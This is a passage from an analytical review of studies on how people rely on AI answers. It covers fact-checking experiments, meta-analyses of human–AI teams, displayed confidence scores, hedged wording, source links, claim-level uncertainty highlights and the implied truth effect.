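The two studies seem to disagree. Jain and colleagues found that people rely too much on an AI's verdicts, while Agarwal and colleagues found that people don't respond to the AI enough. For example, when participants in the second study saw a probability of 81%, they were right 78% of the time, but they would have been right 81% of the time if they had always answered "true".

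The findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 statements, and the same people judge them with and without its verdicts:

| | Without AI | With AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| People right where the AI is right (90 statements) | 65 | 80 |
| People right where the AI is wrong (10 statements) | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 70 | 83 |

The people over-rely on the AI by the first study's measure, because they do worse than before on the statements it gets wrong. They also respond too little to it by the second study's measure, because they would have got 90 answers right instead of 83 if they had accepted every verdict. The first study found both problems in the same raters, who still rejected 14% of the AI's correct verdicts when they saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts.

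The studies also gave participants different information. A chain of reasoning can persuade someone to drop a correct view, whereas a bare probability offers no argument. The first study analyzed reliance only on doubtful sentences, where following the AI was right about 60% of the time. The second found the largest losses where the AI was confident and people would have done well to follow it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the weak response mainly to people's overconfidence in what they know or find themselves. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. This may not apply to experts, since an earlier study found that radiologists gave AI too little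 weight and showed no sign of overconfidence in their own judgment.

People also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. Across all statements, people who saw the AI's probability used outside sources 63% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. The reduced effort had little effect on accuracy overall. The main exception was statements the AI rated as probably false, where the estimated accuracy of people's own information fell by 2.7 points.

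So people can put less effort into checking and still give their own opinion too much weight. Someone who skips a search because the AI seems sure may nevertheless override it on a hunch. Routing avoids this on the confident items by not asking people about them at all. (Users of an ordinary chatbot see every answer, so displaying confidence to them raises different problems.)

### How routing differs from most human–AI combinations

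Combining the two sources does not usually beat the better one alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better.

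| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination compared with the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One set of experiments used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI help 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with AI help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, though their analysis did not test this.

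In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision on every case. The second fact-checking study tested a similar policy, in which people saw the AI's probability and decided every case. That policy scored 72.3%, below the AI's 73.3%. In the first study, people with AI help did not beat the AI alone on the full set of sentences either. Routing instead gives people mainly the cases on which they have an advantage.

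Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far from statistically significant. Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference overall.

A later analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Studies that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both measures, but they may differ in other ways, such as the type of task, so the division of labor may not be the cause. The agents could also have misread some papers, and the researchers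 checked only 30 at each stage.

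## Does showing a confidence score help people reject wrong answers?

A routing system acts on a confidence signal without involving the user. In an ordinary chatbot, the user reads every answer, so the signal can help them only if the developer displays it. The developer might show a percentage, a label such as "low confidence", a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", or a second answer that differs from the first. Any of these could lead people to reject more answers, but they may do so only because they trust all answers less. People detect errors better only if their hit rate (the share of wrong answers they reject) rises without a matching rise in false alarms (correct answers they reject).

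### When a score can help

A displayed score makes a reader's final answers more accurate only under three conditions. The score must discriminate between right and wrong answers. The reader must know something that the score doesn't reflect, or be able to check the answer. And the reader must act on the score. The routing formula therefore needs one more term:

Gain in accuracy = share of answers marked doubtful × share of those the reader replaces × (reader's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

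Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, and 200 of those 1,000 have a low confidence score. If the score helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the AI might be right on only 60% of those 200.

| What readers do with the 200 doubtful answers | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up all of them and get 80% right | +40 |
| Look up a quarter of them and get 80% right | +10 |
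| Replace all of them with guesses that are right 50% of the time | −20 |
| Look up all of them, but the score does not discriminate (AI right on 90%) | −20 |

People need less knowledge of their own to use a confidence score when they can leave a question unanswered. For example, someone whose chatbot recommends a pill can decline to take it based on a low score alone, which avoids some bad advice at the risk of rejecting some that is good. Most experiments require participants to give an answer, so they don't measure this benefit.

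### Percentages

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a well-calibrated confidence score. They asked 72 people to judge from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a guess and then chose between it and the prediction of a machine-learning model (not a language model). Half of them also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people (for example, "correct 8 times out of 10").

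Showing the confidence score mostly led people to accept confident verdicts, and did much less to make them reject doubtful ones. Without the score, people adopted the model's verdict about equally often whatever its confidence. With it, they adopted the verdict more often when confidence was above 80%. The score made little difference between 60% and 80%, and below 60% people seemed to rely on the model slightly less.

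Final accuracy did not measurably improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, which was more accurate at every level of confidence. People mostly agreed with the model already when it was confident, and their own guesses were no better than the model's when it was unsure. Zhang and colleagues also gave some participants a fact that the model lacked, the person's marital status, but the model was only about one percentage point less accurate without it, so the extra knowledge was worth little. Palod and colleagues attribute this kind of result to people being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Zhang and colleagues' study had only nine people in each version of the task, so it could have missed a modest gain.

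In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. Compared with people who saw no bar, this group did not agree with the model more often, felt less confident in their own answers, and was not reliably more accurate. The signal may have been poor, because Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers on which the model's stated confidence tracked correctness.

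In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study, showing people a calibrated probability raised their accuracy compared with giving them no AI help. That comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of learning which verdict the AI favored.

A confidence score can also change how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. The average was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was correct had a smaller effect.

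### What people think "confidence" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*, a project of the University of Copenhagen and Meta.

The eight interviewees, Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medication, with different indicators of confidence. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

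Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" has little reason to check, while someone who reads it correctly should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of where the number came from. Interviewees could accept low confidence in a right answer, but high confidence in a wrong one would make one of them "very mad" and put some off the product.

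The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least monthly. When asked whether they checked its answers, 94.7% said sometimes, 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. Those who checked mostly searched online, read the sources the chatbot gave or looked at what other people had said about the topic. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods, but people may want a warning without thinking to ask for one. In the survey, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes.

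### A test with 5,151 people

In the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right or wrong. In one wrong answer, the chatbot recommended watering the snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight.

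Warren and colleagues compared six displays:

- no indicator
- a high- or low-confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons for sources
- source icons with wording that expressed high or low confidence

One experiment varied the chatbot's confidence between high and low, independently of whether its answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

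Before learning which answers were correct, participants gave an average accuracy rating of 3.77 to answers labeled high confidence and 3.62 to those labeled low confidence. Average ratings for right and wrong answers differed by almost the same amount. A low-confidence label lowered the ratings of both right and wrong answers, but the average stayed on the "accurate" side of the scale. The type of indicator explained only about 0.2% of the variation in ratings, and ratings with an indicator often did not differ from those without one.

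The indicators were unrelated to correctness, so they could not have helped anyone find errors, but the results suggest how much a perfect indicator would help. If every right answer were marked high-confidence and every wrong one low-confidence, the two effects together would separate the ratings of right and wrong answers by about 0.3 points. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, that is an AUC of about 0.59, compared with about 0.55 from the text alone. This estimate is probably too low for a real product, since participants saw one example and had no reason to believe the indicator was reliable.

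The indicators had a small effect on trust before participants learned whether the answer was right. Once they learned, the differences between indicators disappeared, and correctness accounted for nearly half of the variation in trust. The earlier effect is more important for judging whether indicators are useful, because a warning that an answer may be wrong has no further purpose once the reader knows.

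Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and 0.41 points after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that overconfident indicators are especially damaging and that developers should prefer cautious ones, but part of the difference may arise because high confidence raised trust to begin with. Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence in their analysis of perceived accuracy.

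The main limitation is that participants had no decision to make. Someone who rates an answer 3.6 instead of 3.8 might still look it up, or might accept it either way.

### Hedged wording

The best evidence for showing confidence comes from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which measured people's decisions. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. In one of these three groups, the answers had no hedges. In another, half of them began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in the last, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems...".

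*I'm Not Sure, But…* reports people's accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and wrong, so we can calculate hit and false alarm rates. For the group without AI, a "rejection" means an answer that differs from the one the AI would have given.

| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.70 |
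| First-person hedges on half | 47.8% | 9.8% | 0.81 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 40.1% | 11.3% | 0.75 |
| No AI answers | 64.7% | 22.1% | 0.79 |

People rejected many more wrong answers when the answers included first-person hedges, but didn't reject more right ones. Their overall accuracy was 72.8%, a statistically significant increase from 63.9% without hedges. The improvement with impersonal hedges was not significant.

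The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The benefit must have come from greater caution. When an answer had a first-person hedge, 34% of people said they had searched the internet, compared with 23% when it did not. The caution may also have spread to answers without hedges. People in the first-person group rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

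Within each group, people rejected both right and wrong answers more often when the answers were hedged. Impersonal hedges raised the rejection rate from 32.8% to 48.0% for wrong answers and from 5.2% to 16.9% for right ones. Accuracy was almost the same on hedged and unhedged answers, as expected from a random signal. Hedges based on a good confidence signal should do better, and the earlier experiments with matched wording suggest that they do, at least for readers' estimates of whether an answer is right.

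These results have a wide margin of error, with only four right and four wrong AI answers, and the breakdown by correctness was exploratory. The AI was unusually unreliable, and the group without it had the highest accuracy, 74.2%, because nearly everyone in that group searched for themselves. First-person hedges therefore offset most of the accuracy lost to a poor assistant, while impersonal hedges (67.9% accuracy) offset less than half. The same caution would improve accuracy less with an assistant that was usually right. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, with a rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

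If random hedges work by making people careful, a permanent warning might do the same. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites evidence that simple, persistent disclaimers can work in controlled tests. But Villavicencio and colleagues point out that major chatbots already carry such warnings and that users still accept wrong answers without much thought.

The choice of words matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases:

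| Phrase | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure in the list is a multiple of 4%, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings, and small differences mean little. People rejected nearly all answers with "I'm not sure", but in the medical study they still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers went on to give supporting details and links, which may have outweighed the hedge. Expressing doubt also doesn't always reduce trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a finding that people trusted a model more when it expressed medium uncertainty.

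Microsoft has adopted first-person hedges in its design guidance, including numerical ones such as "I am 60% confident that...". It warns that measures to reduce over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a product's actual users.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Readers can also look for signs of reliability in the answer itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and source links on 308 people, using 12 factual questions such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly.

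| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only the answer, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the questions were chosen to have surprising answers. Adding explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that clearly raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, though people who saw them still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, so the links could only have influenced them as a sign of credibility.

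Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but gave its population as 213 million out of a total of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so other features of those questions might explain the gap. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

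Telling readers how well an answer is supported may work better than leaving them to check for themselves. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same question, one of them based on better material. Participants chose the better answer as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons. That rose to 165 when the answers came with truthful notes, for example that an answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic. The increase is large, but only 21 people took part, and seeing the answers side by side made the contrast obvious. The notes also described support rather than correctness, and an unsupported answer can still be correct.

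### Visible disagreement

A developer could display self-consistency by showing several sampled answers to the same question. Few studies seem to have tested this with readers. The closest evidence comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams of people answered questions with help from two AI systems. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but they switched only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one was right.

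Disagreement therefore made people more cautious, but it also led them to miss some good advice. Agreement carried the opposite risk, that people would accept wrong answers. Over all questions, the AI systems misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where the team had started with the right answer. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, that figure rose above 10%. If a team's own wrong answer matched one of the AI answers, the team missed the correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

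Showing people repeated samples from a single model would probably create the same false reassurance when the model repeats an error in every sample. When the samples differ, people still have to choose among them. When Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

### Readers without an answer of their own

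People who are unsure of their answer tend to accept advice even from an assistant with a bad record. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave an answer and then received advice. A consistently unhelpful assistant changed their minds 61% of the time when they had little confidence in their first answer. The rate dropped to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when participants were initially very confident and received feedback that the assistant was unhelpful.

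A low score is weaker evidence than that feedback because it indicates only that an answer may be wrong. It is therefore most likely to change the decisions of readers who already have an answer in mind or can easily look one up. Other readers may notice the warning and accept the answer anyway, as participants in the medical study with the uncertainty bar seem to have done.

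## Do flags on single claims help readers of long answers?

A long answer can contain dozens of factual claims, most of them true. One confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show which claims to check, so a cautious reader has to check them all or discard the answer. Flags on single claims could save much of that work by marking the doubtful ones. In experiments, these flags have sometimes helped readers find errors and sometimes only made readers agree more with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

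### How a program flags claims

Suppose a model writes: "Alexander Graham Bell was born in Edinburgh in 1847. He patented the telephone in 1878." A program first splits this into separate claims: Bell was born in Edinburgh, Bell was born in 1847, and Bell patented the telephone in 1878. The last claim is wrong, because the patent dates from 1876. The program also has to replace "he" with "Bell", because nobody could check a claim about "he" on its own.

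The program then scores each claim. The signals already described for whole answers also work for claims:

- **Token probability:** the program takes the probabilities of the words in the claim, usually their average or the lowest one.
- **Agreement across samples:** the model writes the answer again several times, and the program counts how many versions support the claim. If eight out of ten give 1876, "1878" gets a low score.
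- **Probe:** a classifier reads the model's activations at the words that carry the claim, such as "1878".
- **Search-based check:** the program looks up the claim, and a model compares it with the results.

The first three signals come from the model itself, so they can miss errors it makes confidently. A search can catch those errors, but it takes longer and depends on finding a reliable source.

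Finally, the program marks claims according to their scores, for example with a red background for every claim that scores below 50%. Developers can mark only the doubtful claims or also mark the well-supported ones, often in green.

Some problems appear only when claims are compared. In a preliminary study for *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reader noticed that an astronomy text dated an observation to 1054 but the first detection to 1968. Neither date looks odd by itself. Mei and colleagues therefore designed their tool, U-Lens, to mark possible conflicts within and between sentences as well as doubtful words, sentences and passages.

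### Why an unlikely word may be true

A model's token probabilities reflect its choice of wording as well as its knowledge. After "Bell was born in", a model might give "Edinburgh" a probability of 50%, "Scotland" 30% and "1847" 20% (these numbers are invented). All three completions are true, but if the model writes "1847", a program that highlights unlikely words will show it as 80% uncertain.

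A false word can also have a high probability. If a model names the wrong inventor, it may then give that person's birthplace with near certainty. The highlight would miss the birthplace, even though that birthplace is wrong for the inventor the reader asked about.

Claim-conditioned probability addresses the wording problem by checking whether alternative words would change the claim. Another solution is to learn from labelled errors. Mei and colleagues took 150 long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and extracted a total of 7,059 words, sentences and passages. An AI judge with web search labelled each one as supported or unsupported. They trained a classifier to predict the labels from signals such as the uncertainty of the least certain token and the length of the passage. In cross-validation, it had an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.677 for a simple score that needed no training.

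The final version did less well on 30 answers that the researchers had set aside for testing:

| Part of the answer | Share unsupported | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 14% | 0.717 |
| Sentences | 25% | 0.650 |
| Longer passages | 47% | 0.754 |
| All of these | 19% | 0.726 |

A program with an AUC of 0.726 still produces many false flags. If an answer has 50 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the threshold flags 15% of the correct ones, the program would flag about four wrong claims and six correct ones, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. More than half of the highlights would be on true statements, and about six errors would be unmarked.

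### Uncertainty for words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail in the medical experiment described earlier. Four of the AI's eight answers were wrong, and a bar showing uncertainty about each answer as a whole did not help people. Most participants were university graduates, and none worked in medicine. They could follow links in each answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

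Each of the four groups had 48 people. The first group saw no uncertainty information, and the second saw the bar. The third saw a diagram connecting the model's main claim to arguments for and against it, each with the model's stated uncertainty. The fourth saw words shaded red, with darker shades for words with lower token probability. They could point at a word to see its exact uncertainty, or use a slider to hide the shading on more certain words.

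| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Gave the correct answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Accuracy did not improve in any group. Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, which was barely statistically significant. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. If disagreeing with the AI counts as flagging its answer, people's hit rate fell from 48% to 43% and their false alarm rate from 17% to 11%, which implies an AUC of about 0.74 without shading and 0.76 with it. The shading therefore made people more willing to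 accept answers without making them noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure readers about the rest of the text. Some participants used the shading as an "attention guide", while others called it "visual noise".

Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. The figure for link clicks fell from 0.557 without uncertainty to 0.318, and the share of questions on which people searched the web fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. This group was also more likely to report relying on the AI (74.3% compared with 67.5%). The researchers think that people treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. (The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers, 0.118 and 0.204, are both below its overall figure.)

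The drop in searching may have done less harm than it seems. People who saw the diagram searched on 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong, but only 15.7% when it was right. The first figure is about the same as the overall rate in the group that wasn't shown uncertainty. People may have used the diagram to decide when a search was worthwhile. If so, it saved them some effort without making their answers more accurate.

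#### Why accuracy did not improve

The published screenshots make it less likely that the whole-answer bar failed because its signal was poor. They show uncertainties of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87% for the four wrong answers, and 7%, 21% and 52% for three of the four right ones. If each wrong answer is paired with each of these right ones, the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs. Participants couldn't know this because they had no record of how the score had performed on other questions. Some complained that they didn't understand where the numbers came from.

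The difficulty of checking probably mattered more. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident but got only half of the answers right. Some of the links were broken or irrelevant. One wrong answer was that the US drug regulator had approved spironolactone for acne, but one of its listed sources was called "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". A reader had to know that "off-label" means the regulator has not approved that use to see that the title contradicted the answer.

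The experiment can't isolate the effect of level of detail. The word shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used stated uncertainty. The three displays also looked very different, and the diagram set out arguments for and against the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues chose a typical method for each level because they wanted realistic displays, so their results apply to these three designs. A cleaner test would show the same signal in the same visual form at each level of detail.

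### Highlights on doubtful numbers

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest success. In the study, 120 people imagined running a delivery service and chose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants looked up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3, an early language model.

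The tool was usually right about the first two pairs of cars. On the third, its first reply often understated one car's cargo space by giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down. One group saw plain text, a second saw numbers with a token probability of 50% or less in red, and a third also saw the more likely numbers in green.

On the third pair, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colors. The marks helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. The table shows how many of the participants whose first query asked for the full comparison went on to make another meaningful query.

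| | Second pair, reply usually right | Third pair, reply often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Colored numbers | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

The colors led people to check right replies somewhat more often and wrong replies much more often. The word shading in the medical study did not have this selective effect.

The setting was very favorable to highlights. The researchers gave the tool the true measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so a second query gave people reliable figures. Red marks appeared mainly where the tool was likely to be wrong, and because only numbers could be colored, people had few marks to consider. The whole benefit also comes from one comparison of two cars.

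Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine were right on a similarly difficult pair, compared with 47% of those using an AI tool without highlights. That AI tool used a different model, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But people with highlights probably still did worse than they would have with an ordinary search engine.

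### A ranked list of passages to check

U-Lens gives readers more guidance than a color. It lists the doubtful parts of an answer in order of priority. Selecting a part brings up an explanation of what might be wrong and suggestions for checking it, such as searching the web or asking another model.

Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens on 18 people aged 18 to 26. Participants had to check an AI-written biography, account of a historical event or scientific explanation before passing it to a teammate, and could make only five checks per text. For each check, they could open a Wikipedia page, ask a model or rely on their own knowledge. Everyone did the task twice, once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled the support for each sentence as low, medium or high.

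| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Time per check | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. Participants also found U-Lens less demanding, and ten of the 18 said it helped them work out what to ask a model or look for on a web page. Participants often chose their own way to check, following the tool's main suggestion in just under half of cases.

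A simple formula separates the two ways in which flags could help:

Errors found = checks made × share of checks that land on an error × chance that a check exposes the error

With U-Lens, people correctly identified about 5 × 0.97 × 0.73, or 3.5, errors per text. With sentence labels, 65% of checks were on actual errors, and people correctly identified at most 3.1 errors per text. The main benefit of U-Lens was therefore that it directed more checks to real errors. But people still missed about one in four of the real errors it flagged, even with a Wikipedia page available.

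Only about one check in 40 went to text without an error, far fewer than the tool's signal would suggest. With an AUC of 0.726 and the error rate in the test answers, even a strict threshold that flagged only 3% of correct text would put nearly half of its flags on correct text. One reason for the difference may be that the answers in the user study contained more errors than the test answers, since the researchers excluded nearly flawless ones. Participants may also have used the explanations to dismiss false flags before checking them.

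The study is evidence that a short ranked list of flags with explanations works better than a label on every sentence, but it didn't test whether either works better than text with no flags. Several participants also said they paid less attention to the unmarked passages.

### Effects on trust

Other studies measured what people thought of highlighted answers, but not whether they found the errors. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), 104 employees of a technology company saw an answer about Beyoncé's film roles next to a Wikipedia paragraph with the correct facts. About half of the answer was wrong. For example, it described the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* as a documentary and listed Beyoncé's character in it as a co-star.

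Participants compared three ways of showing how well each part of the answer matched the paragraph: coloring every part on a scale from red to green, coloring only the doubtful parts, and showing numerical scores. Each style came in two versions, one scoring single words and the other scoring phrases. Participants liked color-coded phrases best, and they trusted the AI system more with this display than with plain text.

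The rise in trust is hard to interpret. A system that marks its own mistakes arguably deserves more trust than one that doesn't, but people said they had more trust in the source of an answer that was half wrong. Checking was also unusually easy because the facts were on the page.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in which highlights had the opposite effect on trust. The 4,927 participants, a representative sample of American adults, read answers to nine search queries on topics such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. The text of the answers came from Google's AI search feature, and 817 participants saw it with highlights. Li and Aral added the highlights by hand, using green for statements with a valid reference and orange for claims that conflicted with evidence they found online.

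People who saw highlights trusted the answers less, and were less willing to share them, than people who saw the same text without highlights. Li and Aral conclude that revealing an AI's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. But nobody saw green highlights alone. Some answers had only orange marks and others had both colors, and trust fell further with only orange. The results are therefore consistent with orange marks lowering trust and green marks partly making up for it.

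Li and Aral's participants also clicked less and spent less time on the highlighted answers, whereas colored numbers led people in the car experiment to ask more questions. People in the car experiment had to make a choice and could check the numbers with a search tool. Li and Aral's participants only had to rate the text, and they had little to click on because the researchers had removed the source links from the highlighted answers.

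Lower trust is good if it applies to the false statements but bad if it applies equally to the true ones. Li and Aral measured trust only in each answer as a whole, so their experiment can't show which happened. In another part of the experiment, adding source links raised trust just as much when some were broken or invented as when all were valid.

#### Hiding doubtful claims

Instead of highlighting doubtful claims, a developer could remove them. In 2025, Do and Geyer compared how hiding and highlighting affect users' trust, but we can't tell from trust alone which is better for accuracy. In the earlier example of 50 claims, hiding the flagged ones would remove four errors and six true statements. The share of wrong claims would fall only from 20% to 15%, and readers couldn't check the hidden claims to recover the true ones. Hiding makes more sense with a much better signal, or where a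 false statement does far more harm than a missing one.

### When are claim-level flags useful?

No experiment seems to have separately varied the quality of the signal, the number of flags and how hard the claims are to check. Comparing the studies suggests that all three matter.

The signal has to predict what the reader needs to know. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in AI-written code. According to the summary in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), highlighting the parts that programmers were likely to edit was more effective than highlighting the parts with low token probability. This makes sense because a model can choose among many equally good names for a variable, so the name it picks may have a low probability and need no correction. A prediction of edits is closer to what a programmer wants to know, but a developer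 needs records of past edits to train the predictor.

Fewer marks also seem to work better. In the car study, the colors appeared only on numbers, and the researchers found in pilot tests that schemes with more than two colors were less effective. U-Lens reduced a long text to roughly a dozen points in priority order. The least helpful display, the word shading in the medical study, could put some degree of red on almost any word. (Readers may also start to ignore marks that are often false.)

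A flag helps readers only if checking the claim is quick and likely to settle whether it is true. Participants in Mei and colleagues' preliminary study usually searched the web for names and dates, which they could confirm quickly. They sometimes ignored or postponed points that would take a lot of work to resolve.

The 50-claim example shows roughly how these factors compare. Suppose a reader has ten minutes to check flagged claims, picks them at random, and always finds the error if a claim has one.

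| | Errors found in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| No flags, 2 minutes per check | 1.0 |
| Flags with an AUC of 0.73, 2 minutes per check | 2.1 |
| Flags with an AUC of 0.85, 2 minutes per check | 2.6 |
| No flags, 1 minute per check | 2.0 |
| Flags with an AUC of 0.73, 1 minute per check | 4.2 |

Even mediocre flags double the number of errors found. Once readers have such flags, halving the time per check helps considerably more than greatly improving the signal. A developer might therefore gain more by showing the relevant source sentence next to each flagged claim than by improving the score behind the flag. If readers respond to flags by checking less, as people who saw the reasoning diagram did, much of the benefit shown in the table disappears.

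## Do answers without a flag seem truer than they are?

When some answers carry a flag, readers may assume the rest have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* and tested it on political headlines.

### Two experiments with headlines

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 true and 12 invented. One group saw no warnings. For the other, six of the invented headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

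| | No warnings | Warnings on half of the false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | – | 0.187 |
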